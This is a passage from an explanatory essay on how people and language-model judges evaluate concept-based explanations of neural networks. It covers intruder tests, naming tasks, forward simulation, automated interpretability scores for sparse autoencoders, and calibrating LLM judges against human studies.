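The claim about completeness is true, but it does not depend on subjectivity. Replacing "striped" with "striped or hoofed but not both" would leave completeness unchanged even if everyone understood the same concepts.

The claim about today's automatic metrics is empirical, and a better metric could make it false. This claim is probably closest to what Jürß and colleagues mean, since they write of limited insight rather than none and propose their own metric.

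"Subjective" may mean only that people differ, and researchers can measure by how much, so it does not follow that no measurement could be enough. Children, for example, vary greatly in how well they read, and teachers test their reading all the time.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 51 people saw the same kind of fully correct explanations of a simulated classifier and then predicted its decisions in 20 new cases. They were right 69.0 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If they had all been equally good at the task, luck would have produced a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so most of the variation must come from real differences between people. Another group of 48 saw much less accurate explanations and was right 52.5 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Their standard deviation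 was 12.5 points, close to the 11 expected from luck, so almost everyone in this group was equally poor at the task.

"Subjective" may also mean private. Only the viewer knows whether a row of exemplars makes sense to her, but anyone can check whether she then picks out the right molecules.

If people understand the concepts differently, that is also a problem for inspection and a good reason to ask more people. Another reader might describe HELP's concepts differently from Jürß and colleagues.

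### Theories of understanding

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, the kinetic theory describes a gas as molecules in rapid motion. Anyone familiar with it can see that heating a closed container makes the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder, so the pressure rises.

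Whether scientists can do this depends on their skills as well as on the theory. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it unintelligible that the sun could pull on the earth across empty space, but later physicists reasoned with such forces easily. Intelligibility in this sense depends on a person's training, but it is not a matter of taste, because someone who expects the pressure to fall is wrong. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a similar point about an object falling from a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know.

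What counts as understanding also depends on the purpose. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, knowing how to do or decide something. A cyclist, for example, knows how to stay upright but may be unable to explain it. Both comprehension and enabledness come in degrees. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) also describes a functional kind of understanding, which covers only how outputs vary with inputs, and suggests that it may be enough for most users. Similarly, a driver needs to know that the pedal slows the car, but not how the brakes work.

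People are often poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how each device works, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films, so people do not overrate all their knowledge equally. The exemplars of a concept could easily cause the same illusion, because a viewer who recognises a tyre in every picture may never try to say which tyres the concept leaves out.

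### Abilities and tasks

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) treat understanding as a set of abilities, to avoid relying on the feeling of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds on their account and says that a person understands something if and only if she has one or several of these abilities, which range from recognising content to designing it. This seems too generous, since a person who could only recognise a concept would count as understanding it. Baer and colleagues read the account more cautiously, treating each ability as evidence of understanding but not the whole of it.

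Four abilities matter most for concepts, and researchers have a task for each.

| Ability | Task | What the task misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that exemplars belong together | Intruder test: find the one item that does not belong | Which of their shared properties the network responds to |
| Naming what they share | Describe the concept, or choose its name from a list | Whether the name fits new cases, and whether the concept affects the output |
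| Predicting the model | Forward simulation: predict the output for a new input | Whether the person knows why the model gives that output |
| Noticing the model's errors | Forward simulation with many inputs that the model gets wrong | What inside the network causes the errors |

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes another task, counterfactual simulation, in which participants say how to change an input so that the model's output changes. If a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, for example, a participant might suggest removing the nitro group, and the researchers could then run the altered molecule through the network. This task is harder to do by habit or guesswork than choosing between two classes.

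### Finding the intruder

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. Nobody names these groups in advance, so they resemble discovered concepts. Researchers had usually judged topic models by held-out likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the words in documents it was not trained on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge the word groups instead.

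Mayhew (2013) describes the procedure in lecture slides on the paper. The researchers take the five most probable words of a topic and add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. They shuffle the six words and ask a participant to find the intruder. For the topic "goal, match, striker, league, referee", the intruder might be "senate". A participant who guesses has a one in six chance of being right. Because the intruder is a common word in another topic, participants can't find it just by looking for a rare word.

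Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model in this way, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found that models with a better held-out likelihood can have less meaningful topics. Held-out likelihood is used to judge topic models much like completeness is used to judge concepts, so this is good evidence that a predictive score can improve while people understand less. It is also evidence against the claim that no measurement could be enough, because the intruder test, which detected the difference, is itself a measurement.

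Ghorbani and colleagues used the test for ACE in 2019. Thirty participants had to find the odd one out of six images, in 15 questions with ACE's concepts and 15 with hand-labelled concepts. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for the hand-labelled ones. This shows that ACE's patches look coherent, but the test was so easy that it could hardly have distinguished a good method from a very good one. In the HU-MCD study, participants had to choose among five concepts from the same class, and they matched only 43 per cent of ACE's regions correctly.

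The difficulty of spotting an intruder depends on where it comes from. A patch of zebra skin is easy to spot among police logos, while a tyre from the same police van is harder. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore describes a test in which the intruder belongs to a different concept of the same class. Each of 73 participants looked for 30 intruders, half among exemplars of concepts and half among exemplars of narrower sub-concepts. Because every participant did both halves, a difference in results between them could not come from one group of people being better at the task.

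Even a harder intruder test does not show which concept the participant has in mind. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) contains an example with five animal pictures in which the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. One participant may think the concept excludes birds and another that it excludes black animals, and both will give the right answer. If the network responds to coat colour, the first participant has misunderstood the concept but still passes the test.

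The same study, in which 72 users answered 18 questions each, also had a matching task that could separate the two. Participants saw four images of a concept and chose another image that belongs to it. If the options included a white bird and a black dog, a person who thinks the concept excludes birds would choose the dog, and one who thinks it excludes black animals would choose the bird. The clicking task in the 2026 study of sparse autoencoder features is similar because participants have to find the feature in a new image without putting it into words.

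### Naming the concept

People can see that things belong together without agreeing on a name. In a second experiment on ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe groups of patches in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. Some of the other answers may have been just as good, because one person may call a patch "face" where another says "person", but the difference can matter if the network responds only to faces. It helps to let people say that they see nothing. In the study with 72 users, participants who could not name a concept were told to write "no pattern".

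In their study with artificial images, Yeh and colleagues avoided the problem of synonyms by having participants choose each answer from a list of shapes. Eight people saw each method. The researchers counted how many of the five relevant shapes each person found, and how many of each person's five answers matched the most common answer to the same question.

| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) |
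|---|---|---|
| ACE, square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, irregular segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Principal components | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

For ACE with square patches, 37 of the 40 answers agreed with the majority, but every participant found exactly three of the relevant shapes. Agreement between people therefore doesn't prove that they have found what affects the model's output. Participants agreed least about principal components, yet found more relevant shapes with them than with either version of ACE.

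ACE's low score was probably due to the concepts it returned rather than to mistakes by the participants. Yeh and colleagues count each shape only once, so a person who answers with shapes 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5 again has found three relevant shapes. They explain that ACE returned the same shape for more than one concept, so a participant could name two such concepts correctly and still lose a point. The number of relevant shapes therefore mainly measures what the method found, while agreement measures how clearly the pictures show it.

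People can also agree on a wrong name. If all the exemplars they see come from police vans, everyone may name the concept "police logo" even though it also covers other lettering.

Some researchers ask participants to rate concepts instead of naming them. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants rated an AI system based on concept images, many of which showed people near railway tracks, and explained their ratings. They often complained that a concept was not precise enough, but never that it was too precise, and they tended to find the concepts too varied. This preference for less variation could be misleading when the variation does not affect the prediction, as may be true of carbon chains of different lengths.

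### How many concepts people can use

A person may understand every concept in an explanation but be unable to keep track of them all. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this with 125 participants from Mechanical Turk and a network that classifies scenes. The concepts came from a labelled dataset and had names such as "bed" and "lamp", so participants didn't have to work out what each one meant.

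Each participant looked at ten images. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each image, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. The interface then scored each of four scene classes by adding up that class's weights for the marked concepts. A fourth group saw ten example images of each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy in predicting the model |
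|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When shown more concepts, people recognised a smaller share of those in the image. The time they spent on each concept also fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4, which may mean they became less careful. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. In a separate question, 82 per cent of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64.

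The limit of 32 concepts is less firm than it sounds, since accuracy in predicting the model was almost the same with 8 concepts as with 32. However, participants in the three concept groups only had to recognise the concepts, not combine them into a prediction. The interface calculated each class's score from the concepts they marked, and Ramaswamy and colleagues took the class with the highest score as the participant's prediction.

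Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the correct concept labels lead to the model's output. A participant who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 per cent, so all the errors came from missing ordinary things such as lamps or marking them as present when they were not. People would probably do worse with discovered concepts, because they would first have to work out what each concept is.

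Participants who looked at ten examples of each class took less time than those who were shown concepts, and were nearly as accurate. Accuracy varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so the gap of about 4 points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study of forward simulation, with 1,150 participants. They tested attribution maps, which highlight the important pixels of one image, but their design also works for concepts. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's prediction and a map for each, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. A baseline group trained without any maps, and a control group saw maps that highlight conspicuous parts of an image without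 using the model.

Colin and colleagues had good reason to hide the maps during the test, because a map that gave away the model's answer would lead to perfect scores even if participants had learned nothing about how the model works. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that some explanations do give away the answer, since the popular method LIME includes a predicted probability in its explanations.

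Participants' own knowledge can inflate the score too. If a model is right about 90 per cent of images, a person who ignores the explanation and names the animal will predict the model's answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. Two of the tasks therefore used equal numbers of images that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly, so that naming the animal would score only 50 per cent. *Evaluating Explainable AI* balances its test in the same way.

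In the first task, the model classified pictures as huskies or wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last round of training, the baseline group correctly predicted 62.9 per cent of the model's outputs, and a group that saw Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1 per cent. The control group did slightly worse than the baseline, so the benefit of the maps did not come simply from having something extra to look at. The task also tests whether people notice the model's errors, because someone who expects it to label a husky in the snow a wolf has understood what is wrong with it.

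The second task used leaves from two plant families that untrained people can hardly tell apart. The best method raised accuracy by about 13 per cent relative to the baseline. In the third task, participants had to predict when the model would confuse two species of fox, and none of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues compared these results with scores on the deletion test, a common automatic measure of faithfulness. Methods that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and were perhaps less useful. This supports the claim that today's automatic metrics are not enough, at least for attribution maps.

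Maps may have failed for the foxes because they show which regions the model uses but not which features of those regions matter. A viewer who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether its width or its pointed tip matters. Consistent with this, the methods were least useful where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike. Concepts might help, because viewers could compare ten examples of the same kind of ear and see what they have in common. *VisionLogic* (2025) adapts the design to concept explanations, including ACE's, and gives participants 5, 10 and 15 training images in three sessions before they predict the model's output without explanations.

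An older experiment, described in a 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues, compared concepts directly with attribution maps. Kim and colleagues, who developed TCAV, trained one network to recognise objects by their appearance and another to rely on a caption printed in the picture. They then asked fifty participants to identify which network relied on the caption. Almost everyone answered correctly with TCAV scores, but only 52 per cent did with attribution maps, about as many as would by guessing.

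The difference is striking, but the task suits TCAV very well, because TCAV gives a score for each concept and one of the concepts was the caption itself. A participant could find the answer by checking which score was higher. The experiment shows that people can read such a score correctly, but not that they could predict what the network does with a new picture or that they would have understood a concept without a name.

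### Predicting well without naming the rule

Baer and colleagues tested prediction, naming and self-rated understanding in the same 200 people, which shows how far these measures agree. Participants looked at curves of 200 points, each with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly decided the classification. Baer and colleagues used no trained network, so they knew the correct explanation exactly and could make it worse by shifting the band to one side.

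Participants completed 20 practice trials with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 new curves without feedback. The band stayed visible, but it could not reveal the answer because it looked the same for peaks and valleys. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap of the band with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
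|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

More correct explanations helped participants, but not in proportion to their correctness. Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70 per cent correct than when they were 100 per cent correct, and did not fall noticeably further at 55 per cent. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent was too small to be certain about. If real explanations behave like this, a method could gain many points on a faithfulness test without becoming more helpful to people.

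Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Of these 23, 12 named the correct rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. The 11 who predicted well without naming the rule would count as understanding the classifier in a study that measured only prediction, but not in one that measured only naming. Of the 14 participants who named the rule, 12 also predicted well.

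The people who predicted well but named a wrong rule may have known the right one without being able to put it into words. Or they may have learned to use the coloured band without forming a correct idea of the classifier. The test cannot separate these two possibilities because the band remained visible. Removing it for a few trials, as in Colin and colleagues' design, might not help, because the peaks and valleys would then be hard to find even for someone who knew the rule. Baer and colleagues suggest interviewing participants or asking them to think aloud during the task.

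Judging the descriptions also involves some subjectivity. Two coders independently decided whether each description was correct, incorrect or missing. They initially agreed on 173 of the 200 and settled the other 27 through discussion. Readers can use the initial disagreement to gauge how far to trust the counts, which they couldn't do if a single researcher had judged the answers.

Self-ratings were the least reliable of the three measures. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works, although none of them predicted more than 75 per cent of the curves correctly. When the explanations were fully correct, participants who rated them more highly also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. Self-ratings are therefore least informative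 when the explanation is poor.

These results come from highlighted curves, and Baer and colleagues leave open whether they hold for concepts. With a concept explanation, the viewer must also work out what the exemplars share before she can use it to predict anything. This extra step is unlikely to make the three measures agree better.

### Participants and intended users

Most of these studies recruited whoever was available. Colin and colleagues used online workers, as did Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose participants rated their own experience with machine learning at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yeh and colleagues tested graduate students. Baer and colleagues required a university degree, but about two thirds of their participants had no technical background.

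If intelligibility depends on a person's skills, a result for one group may not hold for another. For some tasks, skills hardly matter. Anyone can say whether a picture contains a lamp, and Baer and colleagues deliberately chose curves for which no expertise would help. In *UFO* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a developer may be comfortable with a concept that has a probability of 0.74, while a lay user may find it easier to read that the concept is present or absent. *Sparks of Explainability* includes both machine-learning experts and lay people, but a machine-learning expert may know nothing about the subject of a particular network.

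The choice of participants matters for HELP's concepts for molecules, because the people most likely to use them are chemists. A lay participant might see a nitro group as three connected dots and do badly on an intruder test that a chemist would find trivial. But a chemist's knowledge can also make the concepts look better than they are, because she may pass the test by grouping the drawings by their chemical properties, even if the network groups them by something else.

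In forward simulation, a chemist could score well by judging whether each molecule is mutagenic instead of working out what the network will predict. HELP's network is right about 77 per cent of the molecules in Mutagenicity, so a chemist who could always tell whether a molecule is mutagenic would predict the network's output correctly about 77 per cent of the time without looking at any concepts. If the network got half of the test molecules wrong, she would score 50 per cent. Testing a second group of chemists who see no concepts would show how much of any higher score comes from the explanation.

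Such a study would need a fair number of chemists. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group to detect a difference of about 9 points, but participants with fully correct explanations varied more than the researchers had assumed. Giving each chemist more molecules would reduce the effect of luck but not the differences between chemists. Testing each chemist both with and without the concepts would reduce the effect of those differences, but Colin and colleagues warn that people who see both versions in a fixed order learn from the first. Half of the chemists could start with the concepts and half without, with different molecules for each chemist the second time. Even then, chemists who start with the concepts may remember them when they work without them, which would make the explanation look less useful than it is.

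## Whether language models can replace human judges

Tests with people take too long to cover every concept in a large model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated sparse autoencoders with up to a million features. If a person needed five minutes to study the examples of one feature and describe it, a million features would take roughly 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions and test them.

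The resulting scores are useful only if they predict whether people would understand the features. They might be a cheap substitute for human tests, or just another automatic metric that, like completeness, can be high even when nobody understands the concepts.

### How automated interpretation works

The procedure of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is typical:

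1. The researchers run a large amount of text through the network and collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. The researchers put together 100 test passages. Half activate the feature, at various strengths, and the other half are random passages that do not.
4. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini reads the description and predicts which of the test passages activate the feature.
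5. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

Other scores differ mainly in what the second model has to predict. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. In detection, the model predicts which passages contain a word that activates the feature, much as in the procedure above. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation is the most detailed but takes the most computation, so Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing.

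Random passages make the test too easy. Suppose a feature is active only on deadlines, such as "due by Friday", and the description is "expressions of time". All 50 active passages fit this description. If only one of the 50 random passages mentions a time, the second model gets 99 of the 100 passages right. But in ordinary text, the feature might be active in one passage out of 1,000, while the description fits 20. Someone who used the description to find active passages would then be wrong 19 times out of 20. Including near misses, such as passages that mention a time but no deadline, would reveal the problem, as it does when people take the test.

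### Agreement with human raters

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* checks automatic scores the way psychologists check their tests. A score is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to.

Three people each rated 100 neurons and 100 autoencoder features from a small language model for readability, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave each neuron or feature one rating for the words that activate it (the input side) and one for the words it makes the model more likely to produce (the output side). The researchers then compared these ratings with a simulation score from a language model and with their own measures, which they call coherence.

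The input-side coherence score uses the words that activate a concept most, along with the surrounding words that most affect the activation. An embedding model turns each word into a vector, and coherence is the average similarity between these vectors. One concept with a high score responds to "north", "west", "eastern" and similar words. The output-side score compares the words that the concept promotes.

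| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings, input side | Correlation with human ratings, output side |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's score | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Input coherence | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Output coherence | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The language model's score matches human judgments fairly well on the input side but is almost uninformative about the output side. Comparing word vectors works about as well on the input side and costs far less than the language model's score, which came to about a dollar per concept.

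Another person would be a better guide to a rater's opinion than either the language model's score or input coherence. On the input side, the three raters agreed with one another at an average Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree, of 0.77. The language model's score agreed with the raters at 0.54 and input coherence at 0.56.

The language model's score also fell short of the usual standard for reliability, a correlation of 0.9 between two runs on the same concepts. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found a similar score very stable, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of only 0.004 across five runs on one autoencoder. The two studies used different versions of the score, but their results may also be compatible because Chanin averaged over many features, which tends to cancel out errors in individual scores. A score can therefore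 be good enough to describe a whole autoencoder but too noisy to trust for a single feature.

These comparisons show only how well automatic scores predict human ratings. A person may rate "north, west, eastern" highly without knowing when the feature is active, and self-rated understanding was the least reliable measure in the study by Baer and colleagues. Coherence would probably also be low for some features that people can easily describe, such as the one for words beginning with R, because those words have little in common in meaning.

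The researchers measured faithfulness separately, by removing a concept from the activations and recording how much the model's output changes. If h is the list of activations and v is the concept's direction, the activations without the concept are

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The readability measures all correlated weakly with the faithfulness measures, between 0 and about 0.3, so a high readability score is little evidence that the model relies on a concept.

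### Features of untrained networks

Heap and colleagues used untrained networks as a baseline to check what interpretability scores measure. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the randomized models and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the feature descriptions and made the predictions used for scoring.

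For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a word such as "bank", and a language model can describe it correctly. The score correctly shows that the feature is easy to describe, but the feature comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

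Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. They measured this spread by entropy, which is 0 if a feature responds to a single word. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. They therefore claim only that the average interpretability score can fail to show a difference between trained and random models, not that autoencoders find nothing more in the trained ones.

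The result also does not hold for every model. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between trained and random models at smaller sizes. But the gap was smallest in large models, where automation is most needed because they have the most features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite check, keeping the trained language model but fixing parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. When the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values, the average interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. They conclude that such scores cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

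The comparison is weaker evidence against the score than it sounds, because the restricted autoencoder could still learn a good deal. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as "close", and the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, could learn freely. When the encoder was fixed instead, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. The score can therefore detect a sufficiently bad autoencoder, although it barely distinguishes a restricted one from a normal one.

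Korznikov and colleagues also read the passages that activated the best-scoring features of the restricted autoencoders. They found clear themes, including one feature for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", so human judges would have missed the problem too. In the BERT experiment, people saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. Both people and language models were judging whether the examples had something in common, which does not depend on whether the network learned it.

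### Interpretability scores and practical use

Researchers often judge a new autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs activations with only a few active features. Karvonen and colleagues compared this standard with others on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Their eight measures include an interpretability score assigned by a language model and several tests that are closer to practical use. One test changes the features for "Paris" so that the model being studied places the city in Japan, then checks whether that model still expects people there to speak French.

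One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, arranges its features in nested sets. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better scores on the standard measures do not reliably lead to better practical results.

This finding is mostly about reconstruction, which resembles completeness, and is less relevant to the interpretability score. But Karvonen and colleagues note that the interpretability score often fails to distinguish one design from another. Chanin tested this with four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. The interpretability score was not among them, so using it to choose the best variant would be mostly random.

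Chanin found that two of the practical measures could rate an autoencoder worse the longer it had trained. The Matryoshka design had done best on both, which weakens the evidence for its practical advantage, although it also did best on other measures, including the one with Paris. Chanin could test several measures on artificial data whose true features were known, but could not test the interpretability score this way because those features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

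### Language models as participants

A language model can also replace the participants in a forward simulation task. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The language model, or simulator, first reads a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class. Each concept may be represented, for example, by the five words that activate it most. The simulator may then see some examples with the classifier's predictions. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts that come without explanations.

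GPT-4o-mini completed 24,560 versions of the experiment for about seven dollars in total. Colin and colleagues needed 1,150 people for their study of attribution maps.

Non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Principal component analysis ranked below having no explanation. Two Gemini models gave almost the same ranking. The result fits the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which people did better with non-negative factorisation than with principal components. However, ConSim did not include human participants, and Poché and colleagues say there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking.

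The simulator also seemed not to use the explanations. When it was given the real class names, no type of explanation significantly changed its accuracy. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with new simulators and datasets. As in two of Colin and colleagues' tasks, the classifier was right on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70 per cent when given only the task description and the class names. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

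Explanations raised the scores only slightly, and their content seemed to matter little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method represented its concept for dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as a sign that someone is not a dentist. A person would surely find the first set of words more helpful, but the simulator's average score was 0.712 with both methods.

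Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because a method can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. The researchers tested an "explanation" that contains one concept per class, named after the class. It identifies Class_0 as "surgeon" but gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation had the highest score in every test with hidden names, so a good part of the earlier ranking could reflect how well each method reveals the labels' meanings.

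People can take the same shortcuts, but it is harder to find tasks that a language model cannot solve from its own knowledge, because its training text covers almost every topic. The 2026 study found the clearest benefits from explanations in a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. It recommends using difficult or new tasks, including a larger share of the classifier's errors, and comparing results with those from the explanation that only reveals the labels. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

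### Training concepts on a judge's score

In the studies so far, the language model judged concepts after another method had found them. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the language model's score part of training. Its text classifier, ECO-Concept, computes an attention weight for each of its 20 concepts on each word, adds up each concept's weights over the text, and predicts the class from the 20 totals.

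After a first round of training, GPT-4o reads the ten strongest exemplars of each concept and either summarises what they share or reports that it can find no connection. GPT-4o-mini then uses the summary to mark the matching words in 100 exemplars. Further training reduces the difference between these marks and the concept's attention:

comprehensibility loss = average over concepts of [ importance × (attention − mark)² ]

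For instance, a word the judge has not marked that has an attention of 0.9 adds 0.81 before weighting by importance. If the judge finds no connection between the exemplars, all marks count as 0, so training weakens the concept. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

Sun and colleagues then tested the concepts in an intruder test with 42 participants. Each question showed four texts, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table combines the results for seven datasets.

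| Method | Intruders found |
|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 81% |
| Cockatiel (non-negative factorisation) | 73% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 59% |
| ProtoTEx (learned typical examples) | 57% |

ECO-Concept did best on every dataset, but its lead on two of them amounted to one answer out of 60. The 42 participants also gave its concepts the highest ratings for clarity and comprehensibility.

In a simulation test, 24 other participants predicted the classifier's output for beer reviews and news articles. They were right 98.3 per cent of the time on the reviews and 86.7 per cent on the news with ECO-Concept's explanations, 96.7 and 83.3 per cent with Cockatiel's, and 80.8 and 70.8 per cent without explanations. This test is weak evidence of understanding, because the explanations participants saw while predicting included how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could read the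 answer from them. Each participant also saw the texts without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

The intruder test is better evidence that ECO-Concept's concepts are coherent to people. But it does not show that the judge's score made them coherent, since the other methods differ from ECO-Concept in many ways. A version trained without the comprehensibility loss did worse on most measures, but the measures were all automatic, and at least one also came from a language model. The paper does not include the direct comparison, in which people judge concepts trained with and without the loss.

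A language model judge's score loses much of its value as evidence once training has raised it. Before training, a high score suggests that people would also find the concept clear, since the two tend to go together. Training can raise the score by making concepts clearer to people, but it can also do so by finding concepts that suit the judge. For example, a concept that responds only to the word "excellent" is very easy to mark correctly. If training splits a broad concept of praise into several single-word concepts like this, the score may rise even though a person learns less about what the classifier does.

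Simply choosing the concepts that the judge scores highest makes them look better than they are. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, a concept that scores two standard deviations above average will typically be only 1.4 standard deviations above average in human ratings. Training can make this worse, because it may produce kinds of concept that were rare or absent when researchers measured the correlation.

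Sun and colleagues did check the judge against people, who rated their agreement with its summaries between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5, depending on the dataset. But participants saw each summary next to the concept's three strongest exemplars, and a plausible description of three texts is easy to agree with. Asking participants to write their own descriptions first, or to apply the summary to near misses, would have been a harder test.

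An explanation of a finished network that favours readable concepts could leave out others that the network uses to predict. ECO-Concept avoids this problem because training on the judge's score changes the classifier itself, and the classifier predicts from the scored concepts alone. A person may still misunderstand what these concepts respond to.

### Calibrating a judge with human tests

A language model can be useful even if it disagrees with people about some features, because researchers can test people on a random sample and use the results to correct the model's average score. Suppose a language model's average score for 100,000 features is 0.84. The researchers draw 200 of these features at random and give people the same descriptions and test passages. If people score 0.06 lower than the model on average for those 200 features, the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 0.78.

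How much work this saves depends on how closely the language model's scores agree with the human scores. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.70, testing people on 200 features gives as precise an average as testing them on about 333 without the language model. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be as precise as testing them on 2,000. At the level of agreement found so far, a language model saves less than half of the human work needed to estimate an average. It is more useful for searching through all the features, for example to find those worth showing to people.

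The correction is valid only for the kind of features and the people in the sample. For example, a language model may correctly describe a feature as "zinc-binding sites", which a biochemist could use but most other people could not. Researchers would also have to repeat the human test whenever they change the language model or discovery method, or train concepts on the score.

On the other hand, a language model could help people understand some concepts that they would not understand from examples alone, such as "striped or hoofed but not both". If a language model finds such a rule and people apply it correctly to new cases, they understand what the concept responds to, even though they did not discover the rule themselves.

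Calibration would not solve the problem with untrained networks, because people could also describe a feature for the word "bank" and recognise new examples of it.
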